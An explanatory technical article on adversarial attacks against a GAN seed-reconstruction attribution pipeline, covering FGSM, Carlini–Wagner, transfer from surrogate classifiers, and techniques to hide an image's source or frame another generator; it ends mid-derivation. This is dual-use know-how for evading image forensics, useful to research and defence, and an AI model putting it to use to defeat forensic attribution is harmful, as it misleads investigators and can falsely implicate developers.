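# Transferring adversarial examples from a surrogate classifier to a seed-reconstruction attribution pipeline

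## How does the pipeline trace an image to its generator?

Source attribution of synthetic images is the task of identifying which image generator made a given picture. The picture, such as a photorealistic face, is already accepted as synthetic, and the task is to pick its generator from a list of candidate models. This differs from detection, which separates synthetic images from photographs. "Attribution" in machine learning can also mean explaining which parts of an input led a classifier to its decision, which is an unrelated task.

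Demand for attribution comes mostly from forensics. A police force may want to trace a faked image to the model that made it, or a company may want to show that its model did not make an image it has been blamed for. In both cases someone probably wants the attribution to be wrong, so the method has to work even if the image has been tampered with.

In *Not My Deepfake* (also circulated as *On Attribution of Deepfakes*), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed attributing an image to a generator by trying to remake it. Their pipeline searches for the closest copy of the image that each candidate generator can produce, then names the generator whose copy is closest. They also attacked their own method in several ways. In one attack, they trained an ordinary classifier as a stand-in for the pipeline and altered images until the classifier misclassified them, but the pipeline still attributed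 most of those images correctly.

### Generators, seeds and attacks

A generator is a trained model that turns a random vector, called the seed, into an image. (Programmers also use "seed" for the integer that initialises a random-number generator, which is different.) The generators here are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. During training, the generator competes with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, the discriminator is no longer used and the generator is a fixed function g. The same seed s always gives the same image g(s), provided that nothing else in the network is random. In the face generators that Zhang and colleagues used, a seed has 512 numbers, and an image of 1024×1024 pixels in three colours has a little over three million.

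An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system reach a wrong decision about it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Black-box attackers know little or nothing, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall between the two and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

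Without access to the target's inner workings, an attacker can't directly compute which change to an image would do the most damage. The attacker can instead train a surrogate classifier (NIST and Zhang and colleagues call it a "substitute"), use full knowledge of that model to craft adversarial images, and then try them on the target. An adversarial image transfers when it succeeds against a system other than the one used to make it. Transfer is common between ordinary classifiers, and NIST cites several papers that attribute it to overlap between different models' decision boundaries.

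### Two ways to recognise a generator

Zhang and colleagues argue that images can be traced to their source because generators fall well short of reproducing the distribution of real faces, and each has its own biases. If several generators reproduced that distribution perfectly, their images would be indistinguishable. The biases arise because the training data are noisy and incomplete, the architectures have limits, and training starts from random weights. Some are visible. StyleGAN, a face generator from 2018, often leaves droplet-like blemishes, and in one image from its successor, StyleGAN2, a partly visible second person at the edge of the frame has no ear. Others appear only in the image's frequency spectrum.

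One family of methods trains a classifier on such traces. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues showed in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) that each GAN marks its images with a specific pattern, much as a camera's sensor leaves a noise pattern that examiners can use to match a photograph to a camera. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018), Yu, Davis and Fritz trained a convolutional network to find the pattern itself, using 100,000 labelled images per source when they compared architectures. The network could tell apart generators that differed only in architecture, only in training data, or even only in the random weights from which training began. This approach is attractive because an investigator doesn't need access to the model and can train the classifier on labelled images collected by querying an online service.

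The other family is inversion, which searches for a seed that makes the generator reproduce the image. The investigator usually needs the generator's weights, which owners of commercial models rarely release. *IncreFA* (2026) gives this as the reason classifiers have become the dominant approach. (It also counts watermarks as a third family, but those depend on the developer's cooperation.) Inversion also takes more computation with each additional candidate generator, because each one requires another reconstruction.

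By 2026 classifiers clearly outperformed reconstruction-based methods on unaltered images. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network on 64×64-pixel patches and reached 98.9% accuracy over 25 recent generators, at about 3 milliseconds per image. On the eight-model diffusion benchmark from AEDR, a newer reconstruction-based method, their classifier scored 99.5% in pairwise decisions and AEDR scored 95.1%. AEDR's running time rose from 0.27 seconds with two candidates to 1.87 seconds with eight, while the classifier's stayed flat. The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because Livne and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark's images from the released prompts and took AEDR's score from its own paper, but the difference in running time is too large for these details to matter.

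The case for inversion therefore has to rest on something other than accuracy on clean images, possibly robustness. *SPRINT* (2025) cites recent evidence that attackers who adapt to a publicly known fingerprint method can often remove a generator's fingerprint or forge another's. *SPRINT*'s remedy is to keep part of the attribution system secret, which doesn't involve inversion. If inversion, which remakes the image, were much harder to fool, that could justify a good deal of computing time.

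### Inversion before Zhang and colleagues

Albright and McCloskey (2019), in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*, set out the basic method, which assumes that no other generator can make the image as well as the true one can. Their argument for this assumption is geometric. If the seed has 512 numbers, the images a generator can produce form a surface of at most 512 dimensions inside a space of more than three million dimensions. Two generators that differ in their random starting weights, or in the order of their training images, have different surfaces, and two such thin surfaces are very unlikely to coincide everywhere. An image from one generator will therefore usually lie some distance from the surface of the other.

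To find the nearest point on each surface, Albright and McCloskey minimise the mean squared difference between the pixels of the image x and those of g(s):

L(s) = ‖x − g(s)‖² / (number of pixels × number of colour channels)

Generators are neural networks, so one can compute how L changes with every number in the seed and improve the seed step by step. The trouble is that L is not convex. A search can settle in a local minimum, a place where every small change makes the match worse although a much better seed exists elsewhere. Their answer was to start the search many times from different random seeds and keep the best result. For two generators i and j, with best losses Lᵢ and Lⱼ, they summarised the decision as

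S = (Lⱼ − Lᵢ) / (Lⱼ + Lᵢ)

which approaches 1 when generator i copies the image perfectly and −1 when generator j does; at 0 the two copies are equally good and no attribution is possible.

Albright and McCloskey tested the pipeline on 200 face images of 128×128 pixels, half generated by ProGAN and half by SAGAN. It correctly attributed all 100 SAGAN images and 95 of the 100 ProGAN images. ProGAN was harder to invert, even with 20 random starts per image instead of 10. In the failures they show, the search had clearly not converged, and even the best copy from the true generator had the wrong background or the wrong face. They consider being able to see the copy an advantage over classifiers, because an analyst can reject an attribution that rests on a bad one.

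In any method of this kind, a search that converges is not by itself evidence of an image's source, because earlier work showed that generators with completely random weights can produce blurry versions of real images. Attribution depends on comparing the best copies from the different generators, which gets harder as the generators get more alike. With two small generators of handwritten digits that differed only in their initial weights, the method attributed about 55% of the images with very high confidence.

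### The search, step by step

Zhang and colleagues kept the outline of this method but changed the distance measure. Their pipeline takes an image x and a set of candidate generators and runs as follows.

1. Take one candidate generator g and draw a random seed s. If the generator has other random inputs, draw those too and hold them fixed.
2. Generate the image g(s) and measure its distance d(g(s), x) from the target.
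3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the seed, in other words how the distance responds to a small change in each of the 512 numbers. Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, then adjusts the seed, with a learning rate of 0.1. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Note the final distance. Start again twice from fresh random seeds, and keep the smallest of the three final distances. This is the reconstruction distance of g for the image x.
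5. Do the same for every other candidate, and name the generator with the smallest reconstruction distance.

Step 3 can use a gradient because the generator and the distance function are both neural networks. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe attribution as involving "a non-differentiable optimizer". Their description refers to the search as a whole and is open to dispute.

The distance d compares features instead of pixels. Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that is smooth enough to optimise and that tracks human judgements of similarity, and they took it from Inception-V3, a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects. They cut the network off at an early layer, labelled Mixed_5d. The remaining part, f, accepts an image of 299×299 pixels, so the pipeline first shrinks the 1024×1024 images to that size by bilinear interpolation. For each image f returns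 a block of 35×35×288 numbers: 288 features at each position of a coarse 35×35 grid, or 352,800 numbers in all. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the difference between two such blocks:

d(g(s), x) = ‖f(g(s)) − f(x)‖₂

A higher layer would respond more to what the image shows and less to its layout and fine detail. Zhang and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise.

### One decision, with invented numbers

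Suppose the image comes from StyleGAN and the candidates are StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and ProgressiveGAN (ProGAN). The nine searches might end at the invented distances below.

| Candidate | First start | Second start | Third start | Reconstruction distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressiveGAN | 118 | 109 | 112 | 109 |
| StyleGAN | 96 | 41 | 87 | 41 |
| StyleGAN2 | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |

The smallest reconstruction distance is 41, so the pipeline correctly attributes the image to StyleGAN. The attribution margin measures how safe this decision is. It is the smallest reconstruction distance among the wrong generators minus the distance for the true one, here 69 − 41 = 28. Attribution fails when the margin falls below zero. With only two candidates, the margin is similar to the numerator of Albright and McCloskey's score, and the two change sign together.

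Two of the three StyleGAN searches in the table ended at 96 and 87, worse than every StyleGAN2 search, but the one good search was enough for the pipeline to name the right model. This is why Zhang and colleagues use the minimum instead of the average. The averages are 74.7 for StyleGAN and 74.3 for StyleGAN2, so averaging would have led the pipeline to name the wrong model. If the second StyleGAN start had also got stuck, at 90 for example, the reconstruction distance for StyleGAN would be 87 and the margin would be 69 − 87 = −18. The pipeline would then name StyleGAN2 because of the failed searches alone, even though nobody had altered the image.

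An attacker who wants a wrong answer has to close the gap of 28 by changing x. The change can make the image harder for StyleGAN to copy, easier for one of the other generators to copy, or both.

### Accuracy on untouched images

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 faces with each of the three models, using the developers' published weights. ProgressiveGAN was trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the two StyleGANs on FFHQ, another collection of faces. Each image required nine searches, three starts for each of three candidates, so the 6,000 images took 54,000 searches, which they ran on a cluster of 480 GPUs.

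The pipeline named the right generator for 97.62% of the images. The 143 errors were 120 StyleGAN images (an error rate of 6%), 22 StyleGAN2 images (1.1%) and one ProgressiveGAN image (0.05%). Most of them occurred because, as in the invented example, all three searches on the correct generator ended in a local minimum. Adding more random starts reduced the error rate until it levelled off.

A test with human judges supports this diagnosis. Participants recruited online saw a target image together with the nine reconstructions and chose the reconstruction that looked most like the target. The 111 who passed the attention checks picked the right generator 89.81% of the time. For the 631 images with at least three votes each, the majority agreed with the pipeline in about 94% of cases and was never right when the pipeline was wrong. So at least in this sample, a distance function closer to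 human judgement would probably not have corrected the pipeline's errors, though better searches might have.

Some test conditions made attribution easier. The images were generated with every source of randomness except the seed switched off. The true generator was also always among the candidates, which matters because the pipeline picks the candidate with the smallest distance and cannot answer "none of these". In another test, the model that had made each image was removed from a pool in which some models were fine-tuned from others, and an answer counted as correct if it named a model of the same architecture. The pipeline was correct for 1,176 of 1,200 images, or 98%, against 27.3% for guessing. This is useful to an investigator who wants a lead, but it also means that a developer's published model can be blamed for images made by someone else's modified copy.

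A smaller experiment on handwritten digits revealed a different weakness. It used two generators, one with three transposed-convolution layers and one with two. The pipeline compared raw pixels and ran each search from a single random start. It misattributed 2 of the 500 images from the larger generator and 49 of the 500 from the smaller one. In most of the failures, the smaller generator failed to reproduce the image and the larger one made a reasonable copy. The paper suggests that the extra layer may give the larger model more power to reconstruct images in general. If so, the assumption behind inversion has an exception, because a sufficiently flexible generator can come close to images it never made and be identified as their source when the search on the true generator goes wrong.

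### Compression and other everyday changes

Images on the internet rarely stay as their generator made them, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the pipeline on JPEG-compressed images. The error rate was 2.38% on untouched images and 4.3%, 4.6%, 4.6% and 4% at JPEG settings of 50, 70, 90 and 100%, so it hardly varied with the setting. They think this is because the pipeline shrinks images from 1024×1024 to 299×299, which leaves about one pixel for every twelve and removes much of the fine-grained damage from JPEG compression.

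Other changes did more harm:

- Slight blur raised the error to 5%, and a rotation of up to five degrees to 5.7%.
- Zooming in on the central 90% of the image gave 10.3%, added Gaussian noise 12.3%, and random cropping 14.3%.
- Mirroring the image left to right gave 25.3%, although a mirrored face looks perfectly ordinary to a person.

Using ten random starts instead of three lowered most of these figures considerably. Blur fell from 5% to 2.3% and zooming from 10.3% to 5.7%, but mirroring barely improved, at 23%. This suggests that some failures occur because the search needs more attempts to find a seed that closely matches the altered image, and others because no such seed exists. The paper attributes the mirroring result to the second cause, since the generators, especially StyleGAN, could not reproduce the asymmetry of the flipped faces. An investigator can get around this by running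 the pipeline on both the image and its mirror image, which doubles the computation.

### The seed that comes back is a different seed

The search produced images close to the targets, but it never recovered the seeds from which the generator had made the targets. In 18,000 reconstructions, no final seed was closer to the original than the random seed from which the search had started. On average, the difference between the current seed and the original grew from 1.99 to 13.00 during the search.

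Zhang and colleagues call these figures ℓ2 differences, but they look more like mean squared differences per coordinate, which have an expected value of 2 for two independent standard Gaussian vectors. If so, the search moves the seed far outside the range seeds are normally drawn from, which fits their remark that the optimised seeds tend to have larger values. For the handwritten digits, they even started the search at the original seed plus a tiny amount of noise, and none of 1,000 attempts returned to the original.

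Many different seeds lead to nearly the same picture, and the pipeline finds one of these, called "collision seeds" in the paper. It then ranks generators by how closely each can match the image. This ranking is weaker proof of origin than the original seed, which would have been something like a serial number. The evidence for the top-ranked generator is only as strong as its lead over the runner-up.

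### What counts as an attack

Whether a slightly altered image should still be traced to its generator depends on the purpose, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two. Under strict attribution, only a generator's exact output counts as its image, and the smallest change to the image or to the model's parameters must break the link. This is meant for liability cases. If an offender fine-tunes a published model to make illegal material, the original developer should not be held responsible for the result. Under relaxed attribution, the link should survive small changes, for instance any change that stays below a set limit at every pixel. Investigators need this, as do rights holders whose images have been edited to hide their origin.

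Suppose somebody alters a StyleGAN face imperceptibly and the pipeline no longer attributes it to StyleGAN. This is correct behaviour under the strict standard but a successful attack under the relaxed one. The pipeline is designed to meet only the relaxed standard, and adversarial examples against it make sense only under that standard.

The paper also shows why no method of this type could achieve strict attribution. StyleGAN rescales and shifts the signal in each layer by amounts derived from the seed. Someone who can set those amounts directly in the last layer can choose a scale of zero and a shift equal to any picture, and the generator will output that picture. A malicious person could use this to "prove" that an innocent developer's model made an image. For strict attribution, the paper instead recommends a cryptographic approach in which developers keep a tamper-proof log of every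 seed they use and every image they make, and open it for audit when accused.

In the relaxed setting, the threat model assumes that the attacker knows how the pipeline works and which generators are on the list, and can change the image at will before the investigator receives it. The attacker cannot control the random seeds from which the searches start or any other random inputs to the generators. Zhang and colleagues compare these inputs to the keys in a cryptographic system, where the defender may publish everything else. The comparison is a bit generous, since secrecy adds little when a pipeline gives the right answer from nearly every set of random starts.

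Under this threat model, the strongest attacks use the pipeline's own generators and feature extractor. The attack through a surrogate classifier treats the whole pipeline as a black box and needs only images labeled with the generators that made them.

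## How do FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack work, and which usually transfers better?

Zhang and colleagues attacked their surrogate classifier with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one large step. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) takes thousands of small steps, searching for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. C&W works much better against the surrogate, but at the usual settings FGSM images transfer more often, apparently mostly because FGSM changes the image far more. When researchers compared FGSM with a search-based attack at the same amount of change, FGSM images no longer transferred more often.

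### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with this formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct label and θ the classifier's parameters. J is the training loss, which rises as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss, unless it hits the limit of the valid range. The attacker chooses ε in advance. It is the ℓ∞ perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

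For a linear model, the FGSM step does the most damage possible within its ℓ∞ budget. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn. This shift can grow with n even though the budget stays fixed, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

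FGSM works less reliably on deep networks, which are not linear. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet photographs for every ε from 2 to 32 (out of 255). Increasing ε sixteenfold barely changed the error rate, presumably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image and a long step goes beyond that region.

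### A search for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built their attack to find adversarial examples as close to the original as possible. They published versions for three measures of distance. The ℓ2 version looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

while every pixel value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation. The second measures how far the classifier still is from the wrong answer that the attacker has chosen:

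f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′) denotes the logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. The difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, so it is positive while another class leads and negative once t leads.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack must go. Once t leads every other class by κ, f reaches its floor of −κ, and only shrinking δ can lower the total further. With κ = 0 the search settles just across the boundary, while κ = 20 requires an image on which t leads by 20.

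The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the length of δ. If c is too small, shortening δ lowers the objective more than changing the decision does, and the resulting image doesn't fool the classifier. If c is too large, the first steps lower f as fast as possible with little regard for the length of δ, and the perturbation ends up longer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that still succeeds is usually best, and they look for it by binary search.

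The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a separate search for each candidate c. When comparing objective functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient. Like the pipeline's seed search, the attack's search can get stuck in local minima, and Carlini and Wagner also restart it from several random points.

Run directly against Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack succeeded on every image when any wrong label would do, with an average perturbation length of 0.32. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 pixel values, so this length means a typical change per value of about a sixth of one brightness level out of 255. When Carlini and Wagner picked the wrong label at random, their attack still always succeeded, with an average length of 0.96. FGSM produced a randomly picked label only 2% of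 the time, even though they tried many values of ε.

### Both attacks on two pixels

Suppose a classifier assigns a two-pixel image to one of two classes. The score gap is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. It starts at 1 and has weights (3, 1), so lowering the first pixel by d lowers the gap by 3d, while lowering the second pixel by d lowers the gap by d. The decision changes when the gap falls below zero.

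FGSM lowers both pixels by ε, which reduces the gap by 3ε + ε = 4ε. It reaches the boundary at ε = 0.25, where the perturbation (−0.25, −0.25) has ℓ2 length 0.354. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary changes the pixels in proportion to their weights, by (−0.3, −0.1), and has length 1/√10, or 0.316. C&W finds this perturbation at κ = 0 if c is at least 0.2. At c = 0.1, the perturbation that minimizes the C&W objective covers only half the distance and leaves a gap of 0.5.

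So far the two attacks hardly differ, but an attacker who uses FGSM normally fixes ε beforehand instead of searching for the smallest value that works. At ε = 0.5, the step reduces the gap by 2, which puts the image 1 past the boundary. C&W at κ = 0 still stops at the boundary, or in practice slightly past it.

Now suppose the attacker tries these images on a second model that also starts with a gap of 1 but has weights (2, 1).

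| Attack on the first model | Change to the pixels | Greatest change (ℓ∞) | Length (ℓ2) | Gap on the first model | Gap on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C&W, κ = 0 | −0.3, −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C&W, κ = 1 | −0.6, −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.632 | −1 | −0.4 |

Both minimal perturbations fail on the second model, and both larger ones succeed. C&W at κ = 0 transfers badly here because it changes the input only as much as the first model requires, which leaves no margin for the difference between the two models. FGSM at ε = 0.5 has a margin only because its step happens to be larger than the first model requires.

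Unlike linear scores, real networks have gradients that change from one input to another, and a long search can exploit bends in the decision boundary that exist in only one network. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) mapped the decisions of five ImageNet classifiers around one photograph of an anemone fish. They found a small hole in the region where VGG-16 gave the correct label. VGG-16 mislabeled images inside the hole, but the other four networks had no hole there. An attack that looks for the nearest error on VGG-16 could end up in that hole and produce an image that fools none of the other four.

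### Single-step and iterative attacks at the same ε

Kurakin and colleagues made the best-known early comparison. They used four ImageNet classifiers: two Inception-v3 models trained from different random weights, a third Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception-v4. For each model and attack, they altered 1,000 images at ε = 16 out of 255 and tested them on the other three models.

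The "basic iterative" attack repeats FGSM in small steps. Each step changes every pixel value by 1, and the attack limits the total change to 16 per value. Another variant steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The comparison did not include C&W, but C&W also follows one model's gradient over many steps.

FGSM images transferred in 47% to 59% of cases, depending on the pair of models, compared with 30% to 46% for the basic iterative attack and 9% to 15% for the least-likely variant. The order was reversed on the source models, where the least-likely variant succeeded more than 99% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to one network's parameters, although they did not investigate this further. They concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice against a black box.

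The size of FGSM's lead depends on how errors are counted. The rates above cover only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. FGSM fails on its own source model fairly often, so the images that pass this filter are probably the easier ones. Kurakin and colleagues also published unfiltered error rates, which include the roughly 22% of images that these models get wrong even without an attack. Averaged over the twelve pairs of different models, FGSM leads the basic iterative attack by 54% to 39% with the filter and by 51% to 46% without it. FGSM keeps a clearer lead under top-five scoring, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five, but that score is meaningless for a classifier that chooses among three generators.

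### What happens at matched sizes

Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five of their classifiers labelled correctly, altered them using one model and tested them on the other four. One of their attacks was an Adam search similar to C&W, but with a different loss and no penalty on distance, so they controlled the size of its perturbations through the step length. They measured the size of every perturbation as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the ℓ2 length adjusted for image size. The last column below averages their results over all pairs of different models, or over the five models for noise.

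| Attack | Root-mean-square change (out of 255) | Images that fooled the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Adam search, small steps | 1.2–1.6 | 8% |
| Adam search, large steps | 22.5–23.8 | 80% |
| Fast gradient without the sign function | 23.5–23.7 | 82% |
| FGSM | 23.1 | 74% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 23% |

The same search's transfer rate rose from 8% to 80% when its perturbations became about eighteen times as large. Both versions fooled their own source model on all 100 images. At matched perturbation size, the search did slightly better than FGSM and about as well as the fast gradient without the sign function, though a difference of two points means little with 100 photographs. A change of 23 levels is no longer subtle, as the result for plain noise shows, but noise alone accounts for only a small part of the transfer.

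We can therefore learn very little about the methods from a comparison that ignores perturbation size. With Kurakin and colleagues' ε of 16, FGSM produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 32.5 on an Inception-v3 input. Carlini and Wagner's average on the same architecture was 0.32, about a hundred times shorter. If the FGSM images transfer and the C&W images don't, the obvious explanation is that the FGSM perturbations are much larger.

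Which attack transfers better also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. In the two-pixel example, if both attacks are limited to an ℓ2 length of 0.707, C&W's direction takes the second model's gap to −0.57, slightly further than FGSM's −0.5. If neither attack may change a pixel by more than 0.5, C&W's direction reaches only −0.17, while FGSM still reaches −0.5. The choice of norm may have affected the two studies' results in a similar way. Kurakin and colleagues compared attacks with the same maximum change to any pixel. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by that maximum, whereas an iterative attack changes a pixel by less if the gradient there changes sign between steps. Liu and colleagues matched the root-mean-square change instead, and FGSM transferred worst of their three gradient-based attacks.

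Both studies found that transfer rises with perturbation size on average, but a larger budget doesn't help in every case. Liu and colleagues moved one image further and further along VGG-16's gradient and tested it on ResNet-152. ResNet-152 soon misclassified the image, then classified it correctly, then misclassified it again, and so on through four separate ranges of ε.

### Hiding the source and framing another generator

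The figures so far describe untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts. That is enough to hide where an image came from, but blaming a particular generator requires a targeted attack, and these transferred far worse. Liu and colleagues' Adam search made every source model give the chosen label, but at most 4% of the images got that label from another model, and larger perturbations didn't help. The fast gradient methods rarely produced the chosen label even on the source model. One reason is that these methods search along a single line, where few of ImageNet's 1,000 labels occur. Even in a two-dimensional slice through one image, none of the five models gave more than 21 different labels.

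These rates probably overstate how hard it is to frame a generator. With three candidates, there are only two wrong answers, so an image that fools the target has a fair chance of being attributed to the generator the attacker chose.

### Buying transfer with κ

C&W has a parameter, κ, that sets the margin by which the surrogate must misclassify an image, whereas FGSM can produce such a margin but doesn't control it. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on handwritten digits, each on half of the training data, and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of images that transferred rose linearly until κ = 20 and then stayed close to 100%. Transfer to a network trained with defensive distillation, a technique meant to resist adversarial examples, also reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

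Two networks with the same architecture and the same simple task are an easy case for transfer. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports much weaker results on larger ImageNet models. C&W transferred much worse than iterative FGSM, and raising κ helped only slightly while making C&W fail more often on its own model. Iterative FGSM had a fixed budget (ε = 0.3 in the main comparison), while C&W is designed to minimize the perturbation, so the perturbation sizes probably differed a good deal. *TREND* (2020) also found poor C&W transfer at κ = 0 and attributes this to low-confidence examples that fit one specific network. Raising κ to 30 improved transfer there but also enlarged the perturbation in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norm. A higher κ thus improves transfer mostly by enlarging the perturbation, as a higher ε does for FGSM.

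κ is also a poor unit of measurement. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) points out that anyone can rescale the parameters of a common type of network so that all its logits grow while its decisions stay the same. The same κ then demands less than before. Carlini and Wagner's own networks show how large the effect can be: the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. A κ of 20 is a lot to ask of the ordinary network and very little to ask of the distilled one. To judge a C&W experiment on an unfamiliar classifier, one needs the size of the perturbations as well as κ.

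### Attacks designed for transfer

Researchers soon tried to improve transfer by preventing multi-step attacks from overfitting to the surrogate, rather than by using a single step.

One way is to add momentum, which the team TsAIL used to win both attack tracks of the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The attack keeps a running total of past gradients, with less weight on older ones, and moves each pixel according to the sign of that total instead of the latest gradient. This makes the attack less likely to end in a poor local optimum that exists only on the surrogate. In the team's account, one-step attacks "underfit" the surrogate because they rely on a linear approximation over too large a distance, while ordinary iterative attacks "overfit" it because they follow every local change in the gradient.

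The team also attacked several models at once, as Liu and colleagues had done. A perturbation that fools four different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. When Liu and colleagues optimized against four models and tested on a fifth, 94% to 100% of the untargeted images transferred, and the root-mean-square change fell from 23 to about 17. Targeted transfer rose from almost nothing to between 11% and 46%, although these perturbations were larger, at about 30. Liu and colleagues also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose models and training data they did not know. They judged, subjectively, that 18% of the images made on four models received a label close to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

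An attacker with only one surrogate can get some of the same benefit by varying the input. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe a whole family of such methods:

- The diverse-inputs method randomly resizes and pads the image at each step with some probability p. As p rises, transfer improves markedly and success on the surrogate falls a little.
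- The translation-invariant method looks for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. It does this cheaply by smoothing the gradient.
- The scale-invariant method averages over copies of the image with reduced pixel values.

Attackers can combine these with each other and with momentum, and the combinations usually do better than any one alone. Random resizing is particularly relevant here because the pipeline shrinks its input, and random resizing favors perturbations that survive that change.

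Feature-level attacks change the objective instead. They push the activations in a middle layer of the surrogate away from those of the original image and put less weight on the final scores, on the theory that different networks' middle layers are more alike than their last layers. Zhang and colleagues' direct attack on the pipeline uses a C&W variant with a related aim.

Gu and colleagues' catalogue of methods for better transfer includes FGSM as an early entry but leaves out C&W. Their general formula for such attacks maximises the loss within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, whereas C&W seeks the smallest perturbation that achieves a given outcome. A fixed budget makes it much easier to compare attacks fairly.

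The usual measure of transfer is the fooling rate, which is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Like Kurakin and colleagues' filtered figures, it leaves out failures on the surrogate. A low fooling rate can mean either that the perturbations became less effective in transfer or that the target resists every perturbation of that size. To separate these cases, Gu and colleagues describe a measure by Liang and others that divides the damage a surrogate-made perturbation does to the target by the damage from a perturbation made on the target itself, with the same ε. A low ratio means that transfer failed although the target was vulnerable. For the seed-reconstruction pipeline, measuring the denominator requires a direct attack on the pipeline.

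## Is the pipeline really non-differentiable?

The pipeline is mostly differentiable. Its search is a chain of differentiable steps, and once it has found a copy, an attacker can approximate the gradient of the smallest distance with one backward pass through the feature extractor. Zhang and colleagues expected informative gradients to be easier to find on a classifier because the pipeline involves "a non-differentiable optimizer", but the real difficulty is that the search may stop too early, or end somewhere else after a tiny change to the image.

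Whether the pipeline is differentiable matters mainly for direct attacks. An attacker who uses a surrogate classifier takes every gradient from the surrogate, so non-differentiability alone couldn't protect the pipeline from the resulting images.

### Which parts have a gradient?

A function is differentiable if its output changes at a definite rate when its input changes slightly. The generator, the bilinear shrinking and the feature extractor are all differentiable, except at kinks where a neuron switches on or off, which ordinary classifiers also have. Zhang and colleagues rely on this differentiability when they improve the seed by gradient descent.

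Each Adam step is also a differentiable formula that combines the current gradient with running averages of past gradients and their squares. However, the derivative isn't always informative. In its first step, Adam divides each gradient entry by its absolute value (plus a tiny constant), so every number in the seed moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate. A small change to the image leaves this step practically unchanged unless it flips the sign of a gradient entry.

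Once the investigator has drawn the random starting seeds, the pipeline is a fixed function of the image. The attacker doesn't know which seeds were drawn but can average over many possible draws. The pipeline reports the smallest of the three final distances. Where two searches tie for the smallest, that distance stays continuous, but the winning seed jumps and the gradient usually does too.

The pipeline's last step names the generator with the smallest reconstruction distance. This step has no useful gradient because the name stays the same under small changes to the input and then switches abruptly. The same is true of any classifier that picks its top score, and attackers get around it by differentiating the scores instead. In the pipeline, the attribution margin corresponds to the gap between two scores.

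Zhang and colleagues may have meant that a direct attack takes more work to program, since machine-learning software normally carries gradients through an optimiser's updates only if the programmer arranges it. That is a much weaker claim than saying the pipeline is non-differentiable.

### The gradient of a minimum

Let V_g(x) be the reconstruction distance that a perfect search would find for generator g and image x:

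V_g(x) = minₛ d(g(s), x)

and let s* be the seed that attains it. When x changes slightly, V_g changes for two reasons: x moves relative to the old copy g(s*), and the best seed moves as well. The chain rule gives one term for each:

∇V_g(x) = ∇ₓ d(g(s*), x) + (∂s*/∂x)ᵀ ∇ₛ d(g(s*), x)

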